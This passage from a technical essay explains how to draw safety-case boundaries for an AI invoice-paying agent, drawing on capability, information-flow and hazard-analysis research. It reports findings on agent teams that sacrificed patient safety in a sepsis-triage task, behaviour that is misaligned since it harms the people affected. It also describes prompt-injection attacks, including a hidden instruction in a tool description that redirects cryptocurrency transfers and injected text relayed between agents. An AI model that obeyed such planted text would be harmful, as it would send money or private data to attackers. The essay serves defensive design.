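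How much this helps depends on where the mediator gets the account number. If it reads the number from the ledger at the moment of payment, the planner can still change it, because the planner can write to the ledger. Suppose 40 approved invoices averaging £3,000 are waiting. An attacker who took over the planner by email could have it replace all the account numbers and then pay the invoices. The company would lose £120,000 without any payment exceeding the limit.

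The company can prevent this by locking the account number when the clerk approves the invoice. The number would have to come from a separate supplier record that the planner cannot change.

| What the planner can use | The worst that an attacker who controls it can do |
|---|---|
| Full access to the payment service | Send any amount to any account |
| The restricted capability, with account numbers read from the ledger at payment | Redirect every approved invoice, each below the limit |
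| The restricted capability, with account numbers fixed at approval | Pay approved invoices early, late, in a different order or not at all |

With the account fixed at approval, the attacker could still send the clerk a false invoice. But if the invoice used a real supplier's name, the money would go to that supplier's real account. To steal it, the attacker would have to persuade a member of staff to change the supplier record, a familiar kind of fraud that does not require an agent.

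An arrangement-only analysis would show no improvement, because a chain still runs from the inbox to the payment service. Under the tighter bound, the planner and the four components that feed it text can no longer send money to the wrong account. The safety case could leave out all five and cover the payment service, the mediator, the supplier record and the clerk's approval system. It would also have to cover the identity service if the clerk or the mediator logged in through it.

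These exclusions hold only for the harm named in the safety case. If the company also claimed that it would pay its suppliers on time, the planner and everything that can influence it would be back in scope, because any of them could cause a delay.

### Checking an agent's code before it runs

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that applies capabilities to agents through a programming language. The agent writes short Scala programs instead of calling tools one at a time. A compiler checks each program before it runs and rejects any that break the rules on capabilities.

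The check works by listing, in each value's type, the capabilities that value could use. If a function writes to a file, its type lists that file. A function whose type lists no capabilities is "pure", meaning it can calculate a result but cannot write a file, send a message or have any other outside effect. TACIT wraps secret data so that the agent's program can apply only pure functions to it, and the results stay wrapped. The agent can therefore have a trusted local model summarise a confidential contract for the user without seeing the text. The compiler also prevents a program from keeping a capability after the block of code that needed it has finished.

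Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt-injection attacks and added 11 requests that asked for the secrets openly or under a pretext, making 131 trials per model. With the wrapper, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 revealed a secret. Without it, Sonnet revealed secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11.

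The restrictions did little harm to performance. On a test of customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote Scala than when they called tools in the usual way. On a test of software repairs, MiniMax scored 1.7 points lower. The compiler rejected at most 8% of the customer-service programs, and the models usually fixed them in one or two attempts.

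The guarantee is attractive for a safety case because it does not depend on the model. Odersky and colleagues treat the model as a possible attacker, and the compiler applies the same rules to anything it writes. The safety case would instead have to cover the compiler, the software that runs the programs, the local model that handles secrets, and a library of about 1,000 lines. Computer-checked proofs exist for the basic type system, but not yet for the restricted form of Scala that TACIT uses. The guarantee also does not cover outside programs that the agent starts.

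The same check could control delegation. An agent could give a subagent some of its capabilities, and the compiler would reject any subagent code that needed more. Odersky and colleagues have not yet evaluated this with a full team of agents. *LACUNA* (2026), a later agent design, uses the same kind of check to let a model call a tool only where the surrounding program provides the necessary capability.

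### Permissions for existing tools

TACIT requires somebody to describe each tool in Scala, whereas *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) starts from tools that people already use. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The programs that provide the tools, called MCP servers, often run with all the rights of the agent that started them, which is the same problem as with `cp`.

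AgentBound runs each server in a container that starts with no access to the rest of the computer. A manifest file, modelled on Android app permissions, lists the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user then narrows these to particular folders and web addresses. Bühler and colleagues call the manifest's entries "capabilities", but they are permissions in Miller and Shapiro's sense.

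To avoid writing every manifest by hand, Bühler and colleagues had language models draft them for 296 popular servers. They report that developers found 80.9% of the drafts accurate, but this figure comes from only 21 verdicts, 17 of which accepted the draft. They had contacted the maintainers of 96 servers, and about three-quarters did not reply. A comparison with manifests that two of the researchers wrote by hand provides stronger evidence. The drafts matched those manifests on 787 of 816 decisions about whether a server needed a given permission. Most of the errors were missing permissions, which would more often break a tool than expose the computer.

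The container added an average of 0.6 milliseconds or less to each operation, and stopped attacks in which a server tried to read private files or contact an unapproved address. It did not stop an attack that resembles the danger to the invoice agent. The description of a server that tells the time contained a hidden instruction for the model to redirect any cryptocurrency transfer to another account. The model would make the transfer through a different server that had permission to do so. AgentBound did not block this attack because neither server exceeded its permissions.

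### When text is as good as permission

In Miller and Shapiro's model, data provides "only information, not access". Their data diode is safe because a program that receives a number through it gains no new permission. A model weakens this protection because text it reads may lead it to use permissions it already has. The time server had no access to the cryptocurrency account and needed only to get a sentence to a model that had access.

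The theory allows for this, because the time server is related to the model as Bob is to Alice. The tighter bound is hard to calculate, though, because it depends on knowing how some of the programs behave. An engineer can read the few lines of code in a data diode and see everything it could do, but nobody can yet do this with a large language model. The analyst therefore has to treat the planner as hostile, and the bound for the original invoice agent stays at eight components.

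The capability solution to the confused deputy does not help here either. The compiler could have used a capability from the user to write its debugging output. But a supplier who emails an invoice has no capability to take the company's money and should not have one, so the planner has to use its own. The company can limit what that capability allows, as with the approved invoices, but the planner can still act on a stranger's behalf within that limit.

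Odersky and colleagues accept that TACIT does not stop text from influencing an agent. They argue that to do real harm, an injected instruction must either send private data somewhere unauthorised or trigger a capability the agent was never given. The redirected transfer is a counterexample, since it discloses no secret and uses only access the model already had.

None of the 288 attacks on TACIT succeeded in a set of simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, even though the function for sending money accepts any recipient. The attacks failed because TACIT wrapped the contents of files and past transactions, so an attacker's text in them never reached the model. But the wrapper also hides genuine account numbers, and the published interface has no way to pass one from a file to the payment function. To pay a real invoice, the company would need a trusted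 program that decides which text may leave the wrapper.

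## Drawing the boundary by information flow

Under the flow rule, a component is in scope if information from it can influence a sensitive action, such as a payment, or if secrets from the sensitive zone can reach it. Because the rule is based on information flow instead of permissions, it applies directly to attacks like the redirected cryptocurrency transfer.

### Labels and how they combine

The standard model comes from Denning's 1976 paper, *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Denning objected that most access controls governed only who could open a file, not where its contents went next. In her model, every file, variable and user has a security class, and a flow relation lists which classes may pass information to which others. Information flows from one item to another whenever the first affects the value of the second, even if nobody copies anything.

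When a program combines several inputs, the result gets the least restrictive class that is still at least as restrictive as every input. Mathematicians call this the join and write it $\sqcup$. With only two labels, public ($L$) and secret ($H$), the joins are

$$L \sqcup L = L, \qquad L \sqcup H = H, \qquad H \sqcup H = H.$$

A report that mixes one secret figure with ten public ones is therefore secret.

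Integrity labels work the same way. If $T$ means trusted and $U$ means untrusted, then $T \sqcup U = U$, because a single untrusted input could have altered the result. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data in an agent one label of each kind. Suppose the planner reads an amount from the ledger, which is trusted and secret, and a stranger's email, which is untrusted and public. Whatever it writes next has the label

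$$(T, H) \sqcup (U, L) = (U, H).$$

That output is too untrustworthy to order a payment and too secret to send to a supplier, although neither input had both problems.

Labels can also name people. If Ann and Bob may read one document and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both. If the labels named possible writers instead, all three people could have influenced the summary.

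Some flows are hard to see. Denning's example is the statement `if a = 0 then b := 0`. If `b` was 1 beforehand, anyone who looks at `b` afterwards learns whether `a` was zero, even when the program skipped the assignment. Denning called this an implicit flow. An agent creates one whenever an email determines whether the agent makes a payment, even if the account number and amount come from the ledger.

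### Exceptions to the labels

Joins never make a label less restrictive, so after a few steps almost everything an agent holds may be both untrusted and secret. The strictest policy, noninterference, forbids secrets from affecting what an outsider sees. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, points out that this would rule out a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with its owner's free times, since its job is to share those times. The invoice agent has the same problem with both untrusted and secret data. A stranger's email causes it to pay, and the payment reveals something about the ledger to the supplier.

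Useful agents therefore need exceptions such as declassification, which releases a secret, and endorsement, which lets a program treat untrusted data as trusted. Labels record where data came from, so they cannot show whether the company intended a particular use of it. Someone has to decide that and record the decision where a reviewer can find it.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, present a small language for writing agents in which endorsement is an explicit command. They prove that endorsing data weakens only integrity protection, not the protection of secrets. A safety case for an agent written in this language could list and justify every endorsement.

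Dongol avoids writing a release policy for each task by comparing the agent with a copy whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent passes if an attacker can learn from it only what the copy would also reveal. An attacker who tricks the assistant into sending the calendar learns nothing new, because a genuine meeting request would have produced the same reply, but the agent fails if it reveals a private reset code. The test covers only leaks. It misses an injection that misdirects a payment without revealing anything, so the company with the invoice agent would still have to write its own exceptions.

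### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. It builds on a design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, with one model to plan and another to read. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes a Python program for the whole task.
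2. An interpreter runs the program and stores whatever the tools return in variables. The planning model never sees the contents.
3. When a step requires somebody to understand untrusted text, the program sends the text to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against a policy. A policy might stop the program from emailing private data to anyone who may not read it.

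If the user asked CaMeL to pay this week's invoices, an email containing "also send £5,000 to this account" could not add a payment to the program. It could still affect which of the program's existing branches ran, for example by making an invoice look overdue.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo. Without the policy checks, it completed 67% of the tasks using GPT-5.2 and 71% using MiMo-v2.5. With the checks, it completed 37.5% using either model. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs without the checks and in none of 588 with them.

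Most of the protection came from fixing the plan early. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attacker needed a step that no sensible plan for the task would contain. But a fixed plan can still allow too much. When the task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planning model wrote a loop that could carry out any tool call named in the file, and an attack succeeded when the policy checks were off.

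CaMeL also takes more computation to run than an undefended agent. On the median AgentDojo task in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it used 2.8 times as many input tokens (the units of text that models process) and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

### FIDES: checking labels at every tool call

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose one step at a time, so it can react to what it finds. Ordinary code around the model keeps track of the labels:

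1. Every tool result carries an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The conversation's label is the join of the labels of everything the planning model has read.
2. If a result would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES puts it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it.
3. The planning model can ask an isolated model without tools to summarise a variable or extract something from it. The answer goes into a new variable.
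4. The planning model may open a variable, but the conversation then takes on that variable's label.
5. Before each tool call, the code checks the labels against a policy. A consequential action must come from a trusted conversation, and data may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

FIDES makes an exception for answers too small to carry an instruction. The planning model can require a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list, and the label records the answer's type. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted paragraph.

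Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o for both. The attack counts below cover all four benchmark settings and exclude cases the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored.

| Agent | Banking tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 98.8% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 37.5% | 0 |
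| FIDES, no policy checks | 65.0% | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 52.5% | 0 |

The policy checks stopped the attacks in both designs, and hiding data in variables recovered some of the lost tasks. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 16% more tasks on average than the ordinary agent under the same policies. These models are now old, so the completion rates are a poor guide to how many tasks a current model would complete.

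The zeros also depended on good labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company can't label its fields this way because it has no list of future attacks. The researchers also left the typed answers out of the experiment because few of the tasks needed them, so the benchmark gives no evidence about how safe that exception is.

FIDES can cost much more to run than CaMeL. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts both designs to agents that operate a desktop computer. Running 17 tasks cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES, because FIDES processed about 17 times as many input tokens.

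### Flows that the labels miss

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some of the implicit flows that Denning described. When a secret determines which branch of a program runs, CaMeL relabels the variables that branch changes, but not those the other branch would have changed. A program can therefore copy a secret into a variable that still has a public label. CaMeL also restarts failed programs from outside the interpreter, where it does not track labels. Each failure can reveal one bit of a secret, so an attacker could recover all of it through repeated attempts.

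FIDES does not track secrets through an agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues accept that someone who watches the sequence of tool calls may learn a little about them, because preventing this would rule out too many ordinary tasks.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) argues that tracking must follow information that a model has reworded, information that influenced a decision without appearing in the output, and text that returns from memory in a later session. The paper's system, NeuroTaint, detected such flows substantially better than FIDES on 400 test scenarios. NeuroTaint examines records after the event, so it could help a company find flows that its safety case had missed, but it would not block a payment.

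Even perfect tracking leaves an agent vulnerable when its user asks it to act on a file that an attacker has replaced, which matters a great deal for invoices. Garby and colleagues tested their own agent, Randori, in 1,296 attacked runs, and only two attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent had endorsed the file's contents because it could not do the task otherwise. When the researchers removed endorsement, the attack failed, but the agent could no longer carry out genuine requests to act on a file. CaMeL's designers had encountered the same kind of attack and placed it outside their threat model.

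A label can show that bank details came from a stranger, but not whether the stranger is a real supplier. The invoice agent avoids this problem for existing suppliers by taking their account numbers from the ledger, but it would face the problem if it added a new supplier.

### Information that passes between agents

Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent's planning model never received the instruction, but its program pasted the summary, which contained it, into the message assigning the notification agent its task. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

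The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data never reaches the receiving agent's planning model. Averaged over five models, attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

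On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, the extra restriction reduced task completion much less than CaMeL itself did. Protecting each agent separately with CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and separating the channels lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the first step lowered it by 13.4 points and the second by another 0.85.

This is a reason to keep subagents in the same safety case as the agent that calls them. Multi-CaMeL's guarantee also covers only systems where each agent has one parent and all communication is between parent and child. The invoice agent's shared memory breaks that condition, because the marketing agent can leave text there for the planner.

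A company may also run agents from several vendors that track labels differently or not at all. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which each step looks ordinary to the agent that takes it: an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent includes it in a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer.

OpenAgentFlow applies one shared check before every action, whichever agent requests it. It converts clicks, tool calls and other requests into a common format, and keeps the session's history outside the agents. Software around each tool records sensitive values as the tool returns them. If a phone number from the contacts list later appears in an outgoing email, the check can detect it even if a different agent wrote the email. Fixed rules decide the clear cases, and a language model reviews the rest.

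In a test on 1,220 recorded actions, OpenAgentFlow caught 96.6% of the unsafe ones and wrongly interfered with 2.0% of the safe ones. In a live test on simulated Android phones, it blocked 82.5% of attacks. Its matching sometimes missed disguised values. The language model made the final decision on 41% of the recorded actions, including nearly all the unsafe ones, and attackers have often beaten defences that rely on a model's judgement. OpenAgentFlow is therefore better evidence that a company can monitor a mixed group of agents than that it can leave any of them out of the safety case.

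The check also covers only actions that pass through it. If an agent can reach the payment service another way, the shared history does not help. The company would have to show that no such path exists, which the connection rule also requires.

### Two tests for a single session

Tracking every value is a lot of work, but two simpler tests depend only on which kinds of information and action are combined in one place. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining private data, untrusted content and external communication, and the PCI Security Standards Council also advises against this. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make the agent send out the private data. Users can create the combination by accident when they connect tools from different sources, even if each tool is harmless alone.

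Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of three properties in a session unless a person approves its actions or some other reliable check is in place:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, so its rule covers harmful payments as well as stolen data. Either test could help decide the safety case's scope. A session with all three properties would need a full argument about prompt injection, while one with only two would need evidence that the third was absent. Meta warns that passing its test does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

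The planner has all three properties, but a company could miss this if it counted the email subagent's reports as trusted internal data. The company should also treat notes in the shared memory as untrusted, since an attacker may have planted them in an earlier session.

Meta lets an agent change its properties partway through a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Dongol proved that the timing of such a change matters. An injection cannot leak anything extra if, by the time the agent first reads untrusted data, the system has permanently removed every tool the injection could use. The proof assumes that each injection triggers only one call. Removing the tools just before the agent reads a secret is too late, because the agent may already hold other secrets in its memory. For the invoice agent, removing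 tools at the first untrusted read would take away the payment tool as soon as the planner read about an invoice, so the agent could not do its job.

### The rule applied to the invoice agent

Eight components can influence a payment, as they could under the authority rule. Flows in the other direction start at the ledger, which holds suppliers' bank details. The planner reads the ledger and can pass the bank details to the payment service, the email subagent, the shared memory and the log server. The marketing agent can then read them in the shared memory. Counting the ledger itself, the data can reach seven components, all except the inbox, the identity service and the wiki.

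Six components are in both groups, so the rule covers

$$8 + 7 - 6 = 9$$

of the ten, leaving out only the wiki.

The log server is in scope here because it may hold copies of bank details, whereas the connection rule included it because it is an audit log. The marketing agent could write a note that misleads the planner, and it could also read a supplier's bank details from the memory and publish them. A filter on what the planner reads would address only the first problem.

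If the safety case claims only that money will not go to the wrong account, the company could drop the second half of the rule, and the log server with it. If the case also claims that bank details stay private, it needs both halves.

These counts assume that every component passes on everything it receives. Labels can reduce the counts, but only if the safety case also covers the code that assigns and checks the labels.

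### What a typed field prevents

Suppose the company lets the email subagent return only values of a fixed type, not free text, as FIDES allows, and ordinary code rejects anything else. Suppose also that the planner no longer reads the shared memory. The damage an attacker in control of the subagent could do would then depend on which values the planner accepts. The second column of the table gives the most information each field could carry, in bits. The last column assumes that the planner takes everything else from the ledger.

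| What the subagent may return | Information | The worst that an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no: has an invoice arrived? | 1 bit | Start or prevent a routine check |
| One of 40 unpaid invoices | About 5 bits | Change which genuine invoice the company pays next |
| An amount below £100,000, in pence | About 23 bits | Make the company pay the right supplier the wrong amount |
| A British sort code and account number | About 47 bits | Send the money to any account in the country |

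None of these fields can hold an instruction to change the ledger or call another tool. The attacker can therefore choose the planner's next action only from steps the company has already provided for.

The values can still be false. If an invoice is for £3,000, the type check will also accept £30,000. Dongol reaches the same conclusion about designs in which a separate model reads the untrusted text, where an injection can no longer add a tool call but can still corrupt an answer. A short field is not necessarily safe either. An account number is too short to hold a persuasive message, but a thief who can change it can redirect a payment.

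The invoice agent would need an amount from an email only when the invoice was not yet in the ledger. An inflated amount would go to the real supplier's account, so it would not be the harm named in the safety case, though a dishonest supplier could profit from it. If the company also wanted to claim that it pays the right amounts, a program could compare each amount with a purchase order that staff had entered and the planner could not change. The claims about payments would then have to cover the program and the purchase orders, but could leave out the inbox and the email subagent.

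## Drawing the boundary by hazard

Safety engineers start with a harm and work backwards to everything that could contribute to it, connected or not. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) describes how rental cars once stopped the car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the devices, and the cars could not leave until enough tow trucks arrived. No part of any car had failed, and a list of everything connected to the ferry company's computers would not have included the cars.

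The hazard rule covers people and procedures as well as components, and the harm need not be an injury. Slides from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, define an accident as any unplanned event that results in a loss. The definition includes damage to a business and losses that somebody causes on purpose, so a payment to a fraudster counts as an accident.

### Components that inherit a safety level

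IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety systems that rely on electronics and software. Engineers who follow it begin with a hazard analysis. According to the introductory guide *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), this analysis determines whether each significant hazard needs a safety function to control it. Engineers then give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with higher levels requiring stronger evidence.

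Under a guide for assessors from the 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, a program with both safety functions and other functions counts entirely as safety-related unless its designers show that the two kinds are sufficiently independent. If the safety functions have different safety integrity levels, the whole program takes the highest unless the designers show independence and document their reasons. The Association also advises designers to keep the safety-related part small, because a small program is easier to test and less likely to contain errors.

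Carmakers use ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. TASKING (2021), which sells software tools to the car industry, shows how much work inheritance can create with the example of a vehicle control unit that has 150 software components, only 14 of which matter for safety. The other 136 inherit the safety level of those 14 unless the developers can show that they do not interfere with the 14.

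Rushby (1999) explains in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* that all the software in an undivided autopilot is likely to need the highest level of assurance. This discourages designers from adding inessential features, even ones that could make the aircraft safer, such as continuous self-tests. A company might likewise decide against a fraud monitor for its invoice agent because the safety case would have to cover it.

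These rules resemble the card industry's default, but a safety level also determines how much evidence a component needs. Safety engineers can be more lenient about direct connections. Rushby points out that designers can make one aircraft function detect and tolerate bad data from another, so two functions that share a data link need not be treated as one.

Much of this leniency comes from guarding mainly against accidental faults. A company might show that a stray note from the marketing agent would almost never mislead the planner. That is reassuring about accidents, but an attacker could keep rewriting the note until it worked.

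The definitions in ISO 26262 also fit broken components better than misleading ones. "Freedom from interference" means the absence of cascading failures that could violate a safety requirement, and a cascading failure occurs when one element's failure causes another to fail. Haworth (2017), in *A question about ISO26262*, wondered whether the standard was intended to mean exactly this. Read literally, the definition doesn't cover an element that harms another while doing its own job properly. Rushby describes a program that briefly overflows its memory and corrupts its neighbour's data but carries on unaffected. A marketing agent could do something similar by saving a note that suits its own campaign but misleads the planner.

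### Independence in space and time

Traditional aircraft designs give each function, such as the autopilot, its own computer, so a fault in one function has few ways to reach another. Newer designs run several functions on shared computers to save weight, power and maintenance. Rushby's "Gold Standard" for a shared system is that it should contain faults as well as an idealised one in which every function has its own processor and every link has a dedicated line. This requires separation in both space and time:

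- With spatial partitioning, software in one partition cannot change another partition's code or private data, or command its private devices.
- With temporal partitioning, software in one partition cannot affect the service that another gets from shared resources, including how quickly, how regularly and for how long it can use them.

According to Rushby, a lack of spatial separation destroyed the Phobos I spacecraft when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function. Computers usually prevent this with hardware that checks every memory access and is controlled by a small trusted program called a kernel. The kernel and the hardware need at least as much assurance as the most critical function they protect, just as a firewall that keeps other systems out of scope is itself in scope.

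Separation in time is easier to overlook in an agent system. Suppose the company adds a second model to check each payment for fraud, and this checker shares an account with all the company's agents that limits model requests per minute. To avoid delays, the payment service goes ahead with a payment if the checker has not answered within 30 seconds. A large marketing campaign could use up the limit, causing the checker to time out and a fraudulent payment to go through. Giving the marketing agent its own memory would remove the agent's only chain to the money in the original graph, but it would not prevent this failure. The graph would show the problem only if it included the shared account as a component.

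Rushby also offers a testable version of the standard, in which software in one partition should behave the same whether the other partitions are busy or empty. The company could run the planner with the marketing agent off, then with it at full load, and compare the results. This test works only for components that should have no effect on each other. The email subagent is supposed to influence the planner, so partitioning alone cannot take it out of scope.

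Buying software with built-in partitioning does not guarantee robust partitioning either. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing aircraft software, warns that an operating system can comply with ARINC 653, the usual standard for partitioned avionics, without providing robust partitioning.

### Tracing a wrong payment back to people

Partitioning stops a fault in one component from spreading, but some accidents involve no faulty component. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors in its legs to detect landing. Engineers expected the sensors to also produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

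Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such causes in advance. It treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on its beliefs about what it controls and updates them from feedback. Thomas (2024) describes the lander's computer as a controller that falsely believed the spacecraft was on the ground.

The method has four steps, which Thomas (2020) sets out and which the company could apply to its invoice agent:

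1. *Define the purpose.* The analysts name the loss, which is the company's money, and the hazard, which is that money is sent to the wrong account. They also decide where the system ends and its environment begins.
2. *Model the control structure.* They draw who or what controls each part of the process and what feedback comes back. The planner orders payments, but somebody also has to register new suppliers and enter their bank details. A clerk may approve each invoice, and a manager may use the log to look for mistakes.
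3. *Identify unsafe control actions.* For each controller, they work out which commands could lead to the hazard, and when.
4. *Identify loss scenarios.* They ask why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not have its intended effect.

The graph of ten components contains no people, so the second step adds the clerk and the staff who register suppliers. The slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* list four types of hazardous control action for the third step. The examples below show how each type could send money to the wrong account.

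| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Somebody gives an unsafe command | The planner orders a payment to a fraudster's account |
| Nobody gives a necessary command | Staff do not block payments to a supplier that has reported a hacked mailbox |
| A command comes too early or too late | The clerk approves an invoice before staff have confirmed the supplier's new account |
| Control stops too soon or continues too long | Staff lift a block before they have finished checking the new account |

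In one scenario for the first row, a fraudster takes over a supplier's mailbox and asks the company to change the supplier's bank details. The staff follow an out-of-date procedure on the company wiki and confirm the change by calling the number in the email, which reaches the fraudster. The clerk later approves an invoice because its account number matches the supplier record, and the planner pays it.

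This fraud would defeat even the restricted payment capability, which takes its account numbers from a record that the planner cannot change. If the staff wiki holds the procedure for changing bank details, the fraud also brings the wiki into scope, the one component that the other three rules left out. Staff read the procedure there and then type the new account number into another system, so the wiki can affect a payment without any connection to the agent. The log server is also in scope, because the manager needs it to notice a wrong payment and stop the next one. With the wiki included, the hazard rule covers all ten components, the clerk, the registration staff and their procedure.

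Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older hazard analysis methods, STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found and many others, and cost much less. This claim should carry limited weight, since they helped create STPA and their handbook gives no figures for the comparisons. Their accident examples are a better reason to take the method seriously, because they show how harm can occur when every component meets its requirements.

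### Failures on permitted connections

In another example from the handbook, a Navy pilot was told to aim at the aircraft in front and fire a dummy missile as a test. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software, as designed, selected a missile in a better position, which was live. Apparently nobody knew the software could do this.

A payment service could have a similar feature. If a bank rejects a payment, the service might retry with the last account that worked. The planner could then order a payment to the correct account, and the service could send it to an old account that now belongs to someone else. The connection rule would put both components in the safety case but would not prompt anyone to examine this combination.

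A more general problem arises when a company uses the same model to do a job and to check it. If $W$ is the event that the planner gets an invoice wrong, and $C$ the event that the checker does, the probability that both do is

$$P(W \cap C) = P(W)\,P(C \mid W).$$

Suppose the planner gets 1% of invoices wrong and the checker gets 5% wrong. If their errors are independent, the checker will miss about 5 wrong payments per 10,000 invoices. If they share a weakness that makes the checker miss 60% of the planner's mistakes, the number rises to 60. A test of the checker on ordinary invoices would not distinguish these cases.

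Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or flaw makes several elements fail. The certification company exida explains that freedom from interference under ISO 26262 rules out only cascading failures, while independence also rules out common-cause failures. Two unconnected copies of a model may therefore be free from interference but not independent.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives indirect evidence that copies can behave too much alike. Nine agents with identical prompts each chose between two services without seeing the others' choices. They could complete eight jobs only if some chose each service. When all nine chose the service with a recent success, the group completed fewer jobs than it would have averaged if each agent had chosen at random with the best odds. The experiment measured choices,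 not mistakes, so the company cannot use it to judge whether 60% is realistic.

A different model might make a better checker, but it would not remove every common cause. If both models read the same false account number in the ledger, both could approve the payment.

### Teams of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single coding agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Even a program that treated only patients with sepsis would have needed about $1,445 per patient to reach 95%, so the agents had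 to decide which goal to sacrifice.

Teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents did. The tests covered five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement. With Mythos Preview, the most capable, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore cannot assume that a model's teams will be safe on one task because they were safe on another.

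Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tended to stay within their assigned tasks, so they were less likely to test the whole program or fix a problem outside their own part. The researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Averaged across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but after adjustment for these three behaviours the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The link was much weaker in the news task. The model that read the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations.

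Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The same model did much better alone on the sepsis task, so a weakness shared by all its copies cannot fully explain the team's result. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a "safety lead", a coder who was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. On the sepsis task, a team with both scored 32 points higher than the ordinary team.

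All nine agents shared a workspace, so a connection rule would have put them all in scope. But a safety case that examined each agent separately could still have missed the danger, which came from how the manager divided the work. The hazard rule puts that division of work in scope.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that serve different people, as the planner and the marketing agent do. They created 77 scenarios in four settings where people's requests compete for a limited resource, such as a budget or a calendar, and tested up to five models in each. They compared one agent that served everybody with a team in which each person had their own agent. The table gives some of the results for Claude Opus 5.

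| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that can communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers try to merge code before a deadline | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients need appointments at a full clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

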